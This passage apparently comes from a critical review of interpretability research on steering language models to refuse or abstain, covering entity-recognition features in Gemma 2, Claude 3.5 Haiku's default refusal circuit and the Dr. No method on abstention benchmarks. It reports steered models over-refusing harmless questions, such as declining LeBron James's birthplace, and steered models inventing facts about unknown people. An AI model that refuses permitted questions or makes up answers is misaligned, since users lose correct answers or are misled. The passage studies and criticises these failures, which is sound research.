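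The study counts a refusal as a success even when the request is harmless, so a perfect result would be 100 per cent in every column. The experiment therefore measures how strongly the feature pushes the model towards refusing. He and colleagues nevertheless present the high refusal rates on unsafe prompts as evidence that the feature steers the model to refuse harmful inputs. The figures for safe prompts do not suggest that the feature is selective. On Wild Guard, Qwen3-4B's refusals rose by 14 points on unsafe prompts and by 26 on safe ones.

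The scoring adds to the uncertainty because He and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if it contains any of 12 phrases, including "I can't", "I apologize" and "As an AI", anywhere in the text. This method would count a helpful answer containing "I can't recommend this highly enough" or a garbled reply that repeated an apology, but miss a refusal worded differently. They also did not test the knowledge or reasoning of the steered models, so the experiment cannot show whether steering caused the kind of damage that O'Brien and colleagues found.

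The effect of steering strength suggests such damage. Refusal of unsafe prompts peaked at coefficients of about 0.3 to 0.5 and fell almost to zero at larger values. He and colleagues attribute the fall to excessive disturbance of the model's internal representations. Counting refusal phrases does not show whether a model steered this strongly has gone back to answering or has stopped making sense.

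## Experiments with features for known and unknown entities

To say "I don't know" at the right time, a model needs some internal sign of whether it has the knowledge to answer. Ferrando and colleagues looked for such a sign in questions about named entities, a narrow but convenient case. They found some SAE features in Gemma 2 that are active on names the model recognises and others that are active on names it doesn't. They then added these features' decoder directions to the model's activations to see whether its answers changed.

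### Sorting names by what the model knows

The researchers took the names of 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database of structured facts. Wikidata also lists attributes of each, such as a player's birthplace, birth date and teams, or a film's director, genre and cast. The researchers turned these attributes into unfinished sentences, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", and had the model complete them. A program then compared each completion with the database, allowing for small differences in spelling.

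A name counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. Names with exactly one right answer were discarded. The labels therefore describe what the model can recall, which is not quite the same as how famous the name is.

As Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge, some labels will be wrong, because a model can correctly guess an attribute of an unknown entity. Suppose a model guesses each attribute correctly one time in five. It would get at least two of a film's six attributes right about 34 per cent of the time, but at least two of a player's three only about 10 per cent. If guessing is equally easy for both, the films labelled known will include more lucky guesses than the players labelled known.

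The "known" or "unknown" label also applies to an entity's name rather than to each question about that entity. A model may be able to give a player's teams and birth date correctly but not his birthplace, so abstaining is sometimes right even for a known entity.

### One feature for all four kinds of name

The researchers used half the names to find features, a tenth to choose settings, and the rest for testing. For each name, they recorded which SAE features were active at its last token. They then gave every feature a separation score for unknown entities:

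s_unknown = (share of unknown names on which the feature is active) − (share of known names on which it is active)

A feature's score for unknown entities is the fraction of unknown names on which it is active minus the fraction of known names on which it is active. The score is 1 if the feature is active on every unknown name and no known name, and 0 if it is active equally often on both. The score for known entities is the same difference with the sign reversed. Neither score depends on how strongly the feature is active.

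The researchers computed the score separately for players, films, cities and songs, and ranked the features in all layers by the lowest of their four scores. This guards against a feature that does well on players for some incidental reason, such as responding to unusual surnames, but is useless for films. A feature that scores 0.5 on all four types ranks above one that scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, even though the second has the higher average. The researchers also excluded any feature active on more than 2 per cent of random tokens from a general collection of text, since such a common feature is unlikely to be specific to names.

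The main experiments used the top feature of each kind. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the known-entity feature comes from layer 13 and the unknown-entity feature from layer 15, judging by where Ferrando and colleagues' plots begin. The unknown-entity feature is active on the misspelt name "Michael Joordan", the film title "20 Angry Men", and the nonexistent Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

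### Recognition or predictability

Songs released after the models' training data ended offer a further check, because the models should not know them. Ferrando and colleagues collected 283 such titles and counted how often each feature was active:

| Share of new songs on which the feature is active | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature | 53% | 55% | 76% |
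| Known-entity feature | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |

The difference is in the expected direction in all three models, but the unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B failed to activate on nearly half of the new songs. Some titles may reuse familiar phrases, and the researchers acknowledge that some may have appeared in the training data. Even so, a system that relied on this feature alone to detect unfamiliar songs would miss many of them.

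The features might instead track how predictable a token is, because the last token of a famous name is easier to predict from the tokens before it than the last token of an obscure name. To test this, the researchers ran the models on ordinary web text and correlated each feature's activation with the probability the model had assigned to the token. In Gemma 2 2B, the correlation was 0.067 for the known-entity feature and zero to three decimal places for the unknown-entity feature. They conclude that predictability alone cannot explain the features.

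For the known-entity feature, this test is weaker than it looks. The feature is active on only 0.6 per cent of tokens, so its correlation with a probability that varies across all tokens can only be small. If the feature is treated as simply on or off, and token probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.4, a correlation of 0.067 would mean that tokens with the feature are about 35 percentage points easier to predict than the others. The result is more convincing for the unknown-entity feature, which is the one that matters for abstention, although the tokens on which it is active still tend to be somewhat harder to predict than average.

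### Steering the chat model

For the steering experiment, the researchers used the chat versions of the models, which their developers had trained to follow instructions and to decline some questions they cannot answer. They rewrote the unfinished sentences as questions, such as "Who directed the movie 12 Angry Men?", and sampled 100 questions about unknown entities. They added a feature's decoder direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's instruction. They used a validation set to choose a coefficient between 400 and 550. They counted a reply as knowledge abstention if it contained a stock phrase such as "Unfortunately, I don't have access to real-time information".

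Without steering, Gemma 2 2B declined some questions in each of the four categories (players, films, cities and songs). Adding the unknown-entity direction made it decline almost all of them in every category, while adding the known-entity direction slightly reduced the number of refusals. In one example, the unsteered model replied that it had no access to the birth date of an invented player, Wilson Brown. With the known-entity direction added, it described him as a professional baseball player born on 1 August 1994.

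As a control for dilution of the original content, Ferrando and colleagues also steered with ten random SAE features. Another of their tests avoids the problem altogether, since it adds nothing to the stream. They edited every weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream so that it could no longer write along the unknown-entity direction d:

W' = W − W dᵀd

Here d is a unit-length row vector, and each row of W is a vector that the matrix can write. The subtraction removes each row's component along d. The edited model declined far fewer questions about unknown entities. This suggests that the ordinary chat model depends on the direction when it abstains, which steering with a large vector cannot establish by itself. The test is not perfectly clean, because removing a direction also removes anything else the model represents along it. But the stream has more than two thousand dimensions,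 and removing one at random would probably change little.

The effect of steering does not grow smoothly with the coefficient. The researchers print the replies to one question, about the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a player whom Gemma 2 2B does not know:

| Coefficient | Reply of the steered model |
|---|---|
| 0 | Born in Berlin |
| 100 | Born in Germany |
| 200 and 300 | Declines, citing no access to real-time information |
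| 400 | Could not find any information about him |
| 500 | Describes him as a professional soccer player |
| 600 | Unable to provide details |
| 700 | Asks for the correct spelling of the name |
| 800 to 1,000 | Asks about "Leo Barnhart", a soccer player |
| 1,100 | Links "Leo Barnhart" with baseball |
| 1,200 | A broken word, then an apology for lacking access |

With a coefficient of 500, which is within the range the researchers selected, the model invents a profession for a man from a list of basketball players instead of abstaining. The reply at 1,200 would count as abstention because it contains a stock phrase, although the model is no longer writing properly. This one question shows that a coefficient chosen for its average effect can fail on a particular question, but it cannot show how common such replies are.

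Ferrando and colleagues describe the effects of steering in the larger models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, as similar to those in Gemma 2 2B but less pronounced. They publish the refusal counts as bar charts without exact figures. The result carried over only partly to Llama, even though they chose a new feature for each model. Adding the unknown-entity direction increased refusals and removing it from the weights reduced them, but adding the known-entity direction did not reduce refusals.

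### Control over abstention is not judgement

The main experiment uses only questions about unknown entities. The Gemma 2 2B result therefore shows that the direction controls abstention, but not whether it does so selectively.

The available evidence on known entities is not encouraging. The unsteered model correctly answered "Akron, Ohio" when asked where LeBron James was born. With the unknown-entity direction added, it replied that it could not provide "personal details like birthplaces". This is good evidence that the direction has a causal effect, as Ferrando and colleagues say, but the reply is also an over-refusal, which is a failure in an assistant meant to be reliable.

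The Llama experiment has the same problem. Unsteered Llama already declined so many questions about unknown entities that steering could add few refusals, so the researchers also measured refusals on known entities. The model had recalled at least two facts about each of these, so most extra refusals there are presumably mistakes, and a larger effect on this test means a less useful model.

Steering could make a model abstain almost every time it is asked about an unknown entity, yet leave it worse at distinguishing unknown entities from known ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose that an unsteered model declines 40 per cent of questions about unknown entities and 2 per cent of questions about known ones, and that steering raises these shares to 98 and 90 per cent. Correct abstentions more than double, but d′, the measure of discrimination used earlier for safety refusal, falls from 1.8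 to about 0.8. Ferrando and colleagues do not report the pairs of refusal rates needed to calculate d′ for Gemma 2.

The intervention is likely to be poorly selective because it adds the same large vector to every name. Before steering, the feature helps distinguish names because it is active on only some of them. Steering marks even LeBron James as unknown. The original difference between names remains, but the added vector is twice the length of the whole residual stream and probably swamps that difference. A gate like that of Hasanov and colleagues could restrict steering to names on which the feature is active. This would at least use what the feature detects, although results on the new songs suggest that the gate would miss many unfamiliar names in Gemma 2 2B.

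### Less attention to the name

Why should a direction that marks a name as unfamiliar stop the model from answering? Ferrando and colleagues propose that it interferes with recall. To find the parts of the model involved, they used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. For example, they ran the model on "LeBron James joined the" and on "Wilson Brown joined the", then copied the residual stream at one position from the first run into the second. If the model now prefers "Lakers" to "Warriors", that position carries information about the team. They measured the effect as a fraction:

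share recovered = (preference for "Lakers" after copying) / (preference for "Lakers" in the LeBron James run)

The preference is the difference between the scores the model gives to the two words. A result of 1 means that copying this activation was enough to restore the original preference.

The experiments suggested that the model recalls facts about an entity in two stages. Early attention heads combine the parts of a name in its last token. Later heads then extract facts from that token and move them to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. Two of these later heads, in layers 18 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B, do this for several kinds of entity. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, the head in layer 18 promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors", and the head in layer 20 promotes "NBA" and "basketball". For the song "Boombastic", both promote "reggae".

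Both heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. How much a head attends to an earlier position depends on a query from the current position and a key from the earlier one. Adding a direction to the residual stream at the name changes the name's key. When the researchers added the unknown-entity direction there, the later heads attended less to the name, even when the entity was known. Adding the known-entity direction made them attend more. The model would then have correspondingly less or more information about the entity when it reached the answer.

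They used 100 prompts to compare the average change in attention from steering with the entity features with the change from steering with ten random features. The known-entity feature raised attention significantly more than all ten random features in both Gemma models, and more than seven of the ten in Llama. The unknown-entity feature lowered attention significantly more than nine random features in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but more than only one in Gemma 2 9B. The second-ranked unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 9B lowered attention significantly more than nine of the ten.

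The evidence for an effect on attention is good, but it is less clear that this effect causes the abstention. In Gemma 2 9B, steering with the top unknown-entity feature raised refusals but affected attention little more than a random feature did. The attention tests in the Gemma models also used a coefficient of 100, at most a quarter of the strength in the refusal experiment. In the Leo Barnhorst example, a coefficient of 100 did not make the model abstain.

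The refusal experiment also added the direction at the tokens that close the instruction, just before the reply begins. There it could push the model towards a refusal without changing how the model processes the name. Poor recall does not by itself produce a refusal, so some other part of the model has to turn a missing fact into one. Unsteered Gemma 2 2B, for example, lacked the facts about Leo Barnhorst but still gave Berlin as his birthplace.

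The researchers also prompted the models with questions such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no." Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Adding the unknown-entity direction to known names weakened the preference for "yes", and adding the known-entity direction to unknown names strengthened it slightly. The features thus have some influence on the model's answers about its own knowledge, but those answers are unreliable even without steering.

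### From the base model to the chat model

The Gemma SAEs were trained only on the base model, which Google had trained to continue text but not yet to act as an assistant. A base model has no particular tendency to decline questions, so it is surprising at first that its features control refusals in the chat model.

A likely explanation is that recognising names helps a model predict text. After a familiar name, it can draw on specific facts, while after an unfamiliar one it does better to expect something generic. The base model would then already have a signal of familiarity before Google fine-tuned it on data that included refusals meant to reduce false answers. Fine-tuning would only have to connect that signal to refusing. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning repurposed a mechanism from the base model in this way.

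The experiments support this account without proving it. They show that a direction from the base model still affects the chat model, and that the chat model refuses less often when it cannot write along that direction. They do not trace each step from the feature to the refusal, or show when in training this connection formed. Other researchers have since checked whether the model uses the feature in this way, and repeated the experiment on a model with 27 billion parameters.

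### A default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, Anthropic published a study of what determines whether its model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. It reported that the model declines by default. The researchers used features from a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but learns to imitate what the MLPs compute, and traced which features contributed to particular words of the reply. The model is closed, so outsiders cannot inspect its activations or repeat the experiments.

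In one prompt, they asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model did not recognise the name, and it apologised and said that it could find no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features led to this reply. The ordinary user-assistant conversation format seems to activate these features by default, and features for unfamiliar names activated them further. When they asked about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball".

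Interventions supported much of this account. Strengthening the known-answer features on the Batkin question made the model name an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. Weakening them on the Jordan question sometimes made the model give replies such as "Underspecified".

However, activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan. Roughly the reverse happened in Gemma 2 2B, where the unknown-entity direction had a strong effect and the known-entity direction a weak one. The two results need not conflict, since the models, features and strengths all differ, but they count against assuming that activating any feature for unfamiliar names will produce abstention. The interventions on Haiku also needed strengths well above the features' ordinary values, which the researchers took as a sign that they had found only part of the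 mechanism.

The account also explains how recognising a name can lead to a false answer. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. The known-entity features were weakly active, presumably because the model recognised his name, although it did not know the answer. Suppressing these features strongly enough made the model decline. A model cannot decide when to abstain from a feature for familiar names alone, because people often ask about obscure facts about famous people. Ferrando and colleagues found separate features, at the end of the question, that help predict wrong answers.

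### A trial in English and Arabic

A small, unreviewed experiment in 2026 tested a related intervention on the base version of Gemma 2 2B, in English and Arabic. The experimenter took 4,697 transcoder features that were active on "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" but not on the same sentence about Michael Batkin, and added them while the model processed the Batkin sentence. The probability of "basketball" rose from 3.4 to 8.7 per cent with the features at their ordinary strength and to 12.5 per cent at twice that strength, but fell to 1.6 per cent at five times that strength.

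The Arabic version worked over a narrower range of steering strengths. The probability of the Arabic word for "ball" rose from 18.7 to 28.0 per cent at ordinary strength but fell to 5.2 per cent at double strength. The limit depended on the entity, as features for the Eiffel Tower still worked at double strength in Arabic. The model's top answer in Arabic for the tower's location was Dubai, and steering also made Dubai a more likely answer for an invented tower. The features therefore seem to carry whatever the model associates with a name, true or not.

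This is weak evidence about abstention. The base model does not decline by default, and the trial used only a few names and measured next-word probabilities rather than refusals. The thousands of added features also include information about Michael Jordan himself, so the rise in the probability of "basketball" may reflect that information rather than a general signal that the name is familiar.

The trial's control is a further reason for caution. Removing the 4,697 features from the Jordan sentence reduced the probability of "basketball" from 72.8 to 42.3 per cent, but removing the same number of random features had about as large an effect. The experimenter also removed 106 features that Michael Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein shared and that did not activate on the unknown names. This lowered the probability by only 1.8 per cent, less than removing a larger random set did. These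 results suggest that comparing a few known and unknown names may not identify the features the model relies on. They do not refute the single-feature effects in the chat model, which came from a different kind of feature and a different intervention.

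## Tests on answerable and unanswerable questions

Ferrando and colleagues measured abstention in Gemma 2 2B mainly on questions about unknown entities. If a test also includes answerable questions, the model loses a correct answer each time it abstains needlessly. The most demanding benchmarks pair each unanswerable question with an answerable version, which makes it harder for a model to succeed by reacting to topic or style.

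There is some reason to expect steering to help on such tests. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, represent internally whether a problem is solvable but often do not abstain when it isn't. A small amount of steering might be enough to make them use that information when they answer.

### Three benchmarks

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets of text questions. Some questions have no known answer, and others leave out a necessary detail, rest on a false premise, ask for a subjective judgement or depend on outdated information. Among the 20 models tested, larger ones were hardly better at abstaining, and fine-tuning for reasoning made abstention worse by 24 per cent on average.

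UNK-VQA tests models on questions about images. Its roughly 10,000 examples come from altering ordinary image-question pairs in five ways, such as replacing a noun in the question (*UNK-VQA*, 2023). Hasanov and colleagues use a multiple-choice version with three candidate answers and a fourth option, "Unanswerable", in a random position. A model that guessed at random would average 25 per cent on both answerable and unanswerable questions.

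MM-UPD also uses multiple-choice questions about images, but it separates three reasons for abstaining, which *Unsolvable Problem Detection* (2024) defines. Suppose a picture shows a red bus and the question asks for the bus's colour. In absent answer detection, the right answer is missing from the options, which might be blue, green and yellow. In incompatible answer set detection, the options have nothing to do with the question, for example Paris, Tuesday and seven. In incompatible visual question detection, the bus picture is replaced with one unrelated to the question, such as a bowl of soup.

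The main score on MM-UPD is dual accuracy, the share of question pairs for which the model answers the solvable version correctly and abstains on the unsolvable one. A model that always abstains therefore scores zero, as it does on the harmonic mean.

### Choosing the features

Hasanov and colleagues call their method Dr. No. It starts with a "mining corpus", a set of labelled questions for finding features. For images, they took 5,000 answerable questions from GQA, a collection of questions about pictures, and made four unanswerable versions of each by swapping the picture, asking about an object that was not there, building in a false assumption, or removing the right answer from the options. For text, they used 20,000 answerable and 20,000 unanswerable mathematics problems from the Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM) dataset.

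They then filtered the corpus by the model's own behaviour. They kept an unanswerable question only if the unsteered model chose "Unanswerable", and an answerable one only if the model answered it correctly. At the last token of each remaining prompt, just before the model replies, they recorded the activation of every SAE feature and computed its average difference between the two groups:

Δ_j = (average a_j where the model abstains) − (average a_j where it answers)

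Features with a large positive difference are abstention features, and those with a large negative difference are commitment features. A second measure is the probability that a feature is more active on a randomly chosen abstention example than on a randomly chosen answered one, which is 0.5 for a useless feature and 1 for a perfect one. The best feature at layer 24 of LLaVA scored 0.998, with an average activation of 19.87 where the model abstained and 4.53 where it answered. The best feature at layer 16 scored 0.872.

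The score of 0.998 does not show whether the feature detects missing evidence or only the model's decision to choose "Unanswerable". Because of the filter, the model is about to make that choice in every example in one group and in none in the other, so either kind of feature would separate the groups equally well. Hasanov and colleagues warn against reading the score as universal detection of unanswerable questions.

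### Building the vector and the gate

The steering vector combines the top three features of each kind. Each decoder direction is first rescaled to length 1, so that no feature dominates merely because its direction is long:

v = α × (sum of the three abstention directions − sum of the three commitment directions)

If the six directions are nearly perpendicular, v has a length of about √6 × α, or about 12 at a strength of 5. Hasanov and colleagues do not give the length of the residual stream, so it is hard to tell how much adding v dilutes the original content.

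The gate decides how much of v to add. It uses u, the average activation of the three abstention features at the last prompt token:

g = σ((u − τ) / T)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The threshold τ lies halfway between the average value of u on abstention examples and its average value on answered ones, and T is a quarter of the gap between those averages. An average abstention example therefore has (u − τ)/T = 2 and receives σ(2), or 88 per cent of the vector. An average answered example has −2 and receives 12 per cent. The steered stream is:

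h' = h + g × v

They add this amount at every position in the prompt, including those that represent the image, but not to the tokens the model generates. In a multiple-choice test, the model picks its letter from the last prompt position, so the steering affects the choice directly. In the mathematics tests, the model may write up to 1,024 tokens, and the steering can affect the later tokens only through their attention to the prompt. The procedure adds about 1 per cent to running time.

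The filter creates a weakness in the gate. The filter excluded from the mining examples the unanswerable questions that the unsteered model would answer, which are the only questions on which steering can improve abstention. If the abstention features are barely active on these questions, the gate allows little steering there. The method therefore depends on the features being at least partly active on many questions that the model answers when it should abstain.

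### A modest gain on UNK-VQA

Hasanov and colleagues compare steering with several ways of rejecting an answer after the model has produced it. Each method scores the answer's uncertainty and replaces the answer with an abstention if the score passes a threshold chosen on validation questions. The score may be the probability the model gave to its answer, or the entropy of its predictions, which is high when the model spreads probability over many tokens. P(True) asks the model whether its own answer is true and uses the probability that it says yes. Semantic entropy samples five answers and measures how much they disagree in meaning.

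The right-hand column of the table is a comparison that is not in their study. It shows what accuracy on unanswerable questions would be if randomly chosen answers from the unsteered model were replaced with abstentions until accuracy on answerable questions fell to the level in that row.

| LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B on UNK-VQA | Answerable | Unanswerable | Harmonic mean | Unanswerable, if abstaining at random |
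|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 37.5% | 33.2% | 35.2 | 33.2% |
| Abstention prompt | 6.1% | 93.8% | 11.5 | 89.1% |
| Answer probability | 31.1% | 44.8% | 36.7 | 44.6% |
| Predictive entropy | 29.0% | 49.8% | 36.7 | 48.3% |
| Semantic entropy | 29.7% | 47.4% | 36.5 | 47.1% |
| P(True) | 30.4% | 48.5% | 37.3 | 45.8% |
| Logit bias of 1 | 31.2% | 43.3% | 36.3 | 44.4% |
| Logit bias of 2 | 29.4% | 53.8% | 38.0 | 47.6% |
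| Dense steering | 33.1% | 45.2% | 38.2 | 41.0% |
| Dr. No | 31.5% | 50.3% | 38.7 | 43.9% |

Steering with SAE features raised the harmonic mean from 35.2 to 38.7, the highest in the table. It lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 6 points and raised correct abstention by 17 points. The 95 per cent confidence intervals (34.6 to 35.8 without steering, 38.0 to 39.5 with it) do not overlap, so the improvement over the unsteered model is unlikely to be noise.

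Random abstention would produce part of this improvement. Replacing a random 16 per cent of the model's answers with abstentions would reduce answerable accuracy from 37.5 to 31.5 per cent. It would also correct 16 per cent of the model's wrong answers to unanswerable questions, raising unanswerable accuracy to 43.9 per cent and the harmonic mean to 36.7. Unanswerable accuracy with steering was 6.4 points higher than this, and that margin measures steering's selectivity better than the full improvement does.

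By the same measure, most of the uncertainty methods were hardly selective on this benchmark. Answer probability and semantic entropy beat random abstention by less than half a point. Hasanov and colleagues are right that steering outperforms them, but they are weak baselines here. P(True) did somewhat better, and its confidence interval (36.9 to 38.8) overlaps with Dr. No's.

The comparison with dense steering is a better test of the SAE's value, and the margin there is only half a point. Hasanov and colleagues report no confidence interval for dense steering or for the logit bias. They also give the formula for the dense steering vector but don't say whether dense steering used the gate, so the half-point might come from the gate rather than from the SAE's directions.

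The logit bias does surprisingly well for such a simple method. The main results use a bias of 1, but in an appendix, a bias of 2 reaches a harmonic mean of 38.0 and beats random abstention by about as much as Dr. No does. Choosing the bias by its test score would be unfair, so this result doesn't establish that the two methods perform equally well. Still, adding a fixed bonus to "Unanswerable" can apparently recover most of the benefit, since it changes the answer only on questions where that option was already a close competitor.

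All these scores are low. Without steering, LLaVA chose the right answer to only 37.5 per cent of answerable questions, on a test where guessing gives 25 per cent. Steering lowered this to 31.5 per cent, which is too low for a usable assistant. The smaller Qwen3.5-2B gives a clearer result on the same benchmark. It rarely abstained without steering, and steering raised its unanswerable accuracy from 12.6 to 50.9 per cent while lowering its answerable accuracy from 43.4 to 32.4 per cent. Random abstention with the same loss of answerable accuracy would have raised unanswerable accuracy to only about 35 per cent. The harmonic mean of the two accuracies rose from 19.5 to 39.6, compared with 38.3 for P(True), the best uncertainty method.

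### Rewording one option

The benchmark lists abstention as one of the lettered options. This makes scoring easy, but steering might simply make the model more likely to choose the word "Unanswerable". To check, Hasanov and colleagues tried two other phrases in its place and repeated the test with the same steering. They report that steering improved the harmonic mean by 3.3 to 3.6 points with every wording.

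Their own accuracies contradict this for one of the three phrases:

| Wording of the abstention option | Answerable, before and after steering | Unanswerable, before and after steering | Harmonic mean, before and after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | 37.5% → 31.5% | 33.2% → 50.3% | 35.2 → 38.7 |
| The image does not provide enough information | 32.9% → 25.6% | 46.1% → 63.0% | 38.4 → 36.4 |
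| No listed answer is supported by the image | 37.9% → 31.0% | 32.7% → 50.3% | 35.1 → 38.4 |

For the second phrase, the paper reports harmonic means of 34.8 and 38.4, but its accuracies give 38.4 without steering (from 32.9 and 46.1) and 36.4 with it (from 25.6 and 63.0). Either the accuracies or the harmonic means contain an error. If the accuracies are right, rewording the option improved the unsteered model by 3.2 points, almost as much as steering did with the first phrase. Steering the model with the better wording then lowered the score by 2 points because it made the model abstain too often.

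The test does support the narrower conclusion that steering does not act only on the word "Unanswerable", since it raised accuracy on unanswerable questions by about 17 points with all three phrases. Whether the extra abstention does more good than harm depends on how often the model abstains without steering.

### What the ablations leave out

Hasanov and colleagues also ran ablations, which remove or replace one part of a method to see how much it contributes. When they replaced the chosen features with random SAE features, the harmonic mean on UNK-VQA fell to 35.6, about the same as without steering. This is good evidence that the gain depends on the particular directions. Adding the abstention directions alone gave 38.2, and subtracting the commitment directions alone gave 36.3, so most of the gain comes from the abstention features.

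The choice of features is also stable. The researchers rebuilt the image corpus and repeated the search with three random seeds, and each time found the same top five features of each kind at both layers. The harmonic means ranged only from 38.52 to 38.74. The choice was therefore not due to a lucky sample of mining examples from GQA, though a corpus built differently might give other features.

However, they do not report results without the gate, which is the part of the method designed to protect answerable questions. Gated settings did better than ungated ones on the validation questions, but without scores for both versions we cannot say how much of the selectivity comes from the gate. Much of it could come from the model's own scores for the four options, as the logit-bias result suggests.

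### Image and question out of step

Steering helps on some parts of the MM-UPD benchmark, but not all. On mismatched images, LLaVA's dual accuracy is just below the unsteered model's even when steering is combined with the abstention prompt. This result does not support Hasanov and colleagues' description of their method as improving over both the unsteered model and the abstention prompt on all three parts of the benchmark.

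| Dual accuracy on MM-UPD | LLaVA: answer missing | LLaVA: irrelevant options | LLaVA: mismatched image | Qwen: answer missing | Qwen: irrelevant options | Qwen: mismatched image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.6% | 37.2% | 53.4% | 37.7% | 41.4% | 31.2% |
| Abstention prompt | 37.7% | 50.5% | 52.3% | 38.9% | 55.6% | 44.4% |
| Answer probability | 41.3% | 48.4% | 54.7% | 51.1% | 56.8% | 54.5% |
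| Predictive entropy | 40.3% | 49.4% | 54.4% | 54.2% | 56.9% | 55.9% |
| P(True) | 38.7% | 47.8% | 54.9% | 54.9% | 49.5% | 55.1% |
| Dr. No | 30.2% | 45.5% | 57.6% | 52.2% | 58.5% | 50.7% |
| Dr. No and abstention prompt | 39.5% | 55.5% | 52.5% | 52.5% | 60.0% | 54.4% |

For LLaVA, steering alone scores highest only when the image does not match the question, with 57.6 per cent against 54.9 for P(True). When the options are irrelevant, it scores 5 points lower than the abstention prompt. When the right answer is missing, it scores more than 7 points lower than the prompt and 11 lower than answer probability. Averaged over the three parts, steering scores 44.4 per cent, the prompt 46.8 and answer probability 48.1.

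The same prompt that greatly reduced LLaVA's performance on UNK-VQA worked better than steering here. Combining the prompt with steering gave the highest average, 49.2 per cent, but its confidence interval (46.5 to 51.5) includes the averages for the prompt alone and for answer probability.

The behavioural filter may explain the weak result on missing answers. Hasanov and colleagues note that in these cases the picture and question still suggest an answer, which the model has to check against the options. A quarter of their unanswerable mining examples were of this type, but LLaVA seldom abstains on such questions, so the filter may have discarded most of them. The surviving examples, and therefore the features, would then mostly involve other kinds of mismatch.

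Qwen3.5-2B does not show the same pattern, although the researchers say it does. Its steered version leads when the options are irrelevant, but it scores below all three uncertainty methods in the table when the image does not match, the case in which steering LLaVA worked best. It also scores slightly higher on missing answers than on mismatched images. Steering improved Qwen by 14 to 20 points over the unsteered model on every part of MM-UPD, but the two models differ in which kind of question benefits most.

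Some of the published MM-UPD results also need explaining. Steered LLaVA answered 77.9 per cent of the solvable questions in the irrelevant-options test and abstained on 77.4 per cent of the unsolvable ones. If both figures cover the same pairs, at most 22.1 + 22.6 = 44.7 per cent of pairs can contain a failure, so dual accuracy must be at least 55.3 per cent, but the published figure is 45.5 per cent. Every LLaVA result on this part of the benchmark falls below the minimum calculated in this way. Perhaps MM-UPD's strict scoring, which requires the right choice under every reordering of the options, applies only to the dual figures. If so, the ranking of the methods could still hold.

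The logit-bias result is also puzzling. For mismatched images, unsteered LLaVA abstained on 78.1 per cent of the unsolvable questions. With a bonus for the abstention option, it abstained on only 59.3 per cent, although such a bonus should never lower the rate. The two runs probably differed in some other way, which makes the logit bias an unreliable comparison on this part of MM-UPD.

### One setting for each visual benchmark

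For LLaVA, Hasanov and colleagues steer layer 24 at a strength of 5 on UNK-VQA and layer 16 at a strength of 2 on MM-UPD. They used validation questions to choose these settings from 216 combinations of layer, strength, number of features, steering direction and gating. MM-UPD has no validation set, so they used the one from *CLIP-UP* (2025), a rival method that trains a small extra component to detect when an image and a question don't match.

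The steering strength matters much more on MM-UPD than on UNK-VQA. On UNK-VQA, any strength from 2 to 7 at layer 24 gave a harmonic mean between 37.7 and 38.7. On MM-UPD, raising the strength from 2 to 5 at layer 16 reduced the average dual accuracy from 44.4 to 38.9 per cent, almost the same as without steering. The researchers do not report results for the complete UNK-VQA setting on MM-UPD, or the reverse.

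The labels in the appendices make the MM-UPD evidence harder to interpret. The table for this range of strengths is labelled as including the abstention prompt, but its row for a strength of 2 is identical to the main result without the prompt. In the test with three random seeds, average dual accuracies are about 49.1 per cent, which matches the result for steering combined with the prompt rather than steering alone. The evidence that the MM-UPD result is stable therefore seems to apply to the combination.

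### Mathematics and multi-step questions

The text experiments are a stricter test of transfer because Hasanov and colleagues chose one setting on SUM and used it unchanged on four datasets from AbstentionBench. They steered layer 15 of Qwen3.5-2B at a strength of 1. They used another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to judge whether each reply was correct or an abstention.

| Harmonic mean, Qwen3.5-2B | Mathematics average | MMLU-Math | UMWP | GSM8K | MuSiQue |
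|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 71.1 | 62.6 | 64.9 | 82.2 | 61.1 |
| Abstention prompt | 74.2 | 65.4 | 71.6 | 82.9 | 51.6 |
| Maximum token probability | 76.1 | 66.7 | 77.2 | 83.3 | 60.3 |
| Semantic entropy | 73.8 | 60.3 | 78.4 | 82.5 | 60.5 |
| Dr. No | 77.6 | 68.8 | 77.1 | 85.5 | 59.9 |

Across the three mathematics datasets, steering raised correct abstentions from 71.0 to 88.2 per cent and lowered correct answers only from 71.3 to 69.2 per cent. Abstaining at random until as many correct answers were lost would have raised correct abstentions by about one point instead of 17. This is the study's best evidence that steering is selective. The steered model catches many more flawed problems and still solves nearly all the sound ones it solved before, which is close to what a developer would want.

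Steering's advantage over the uncertainty methods is smaller. The best of them, maximum token probability, reaches 76.1, a point and a half behind steering. On UMWP, a set of mathematical word problems, semantic entropy (78.4) and three other uncertainty methods score slightly higher than steering, although Hasanov and colleagues say that steering has the best harmonic mean on all three datasets. They give no confidence intervals for these results. The percentages for MMLU-Math appear to come from about 100 unanswerable questions, so steering's lead on that dataset depends on a handful of them.

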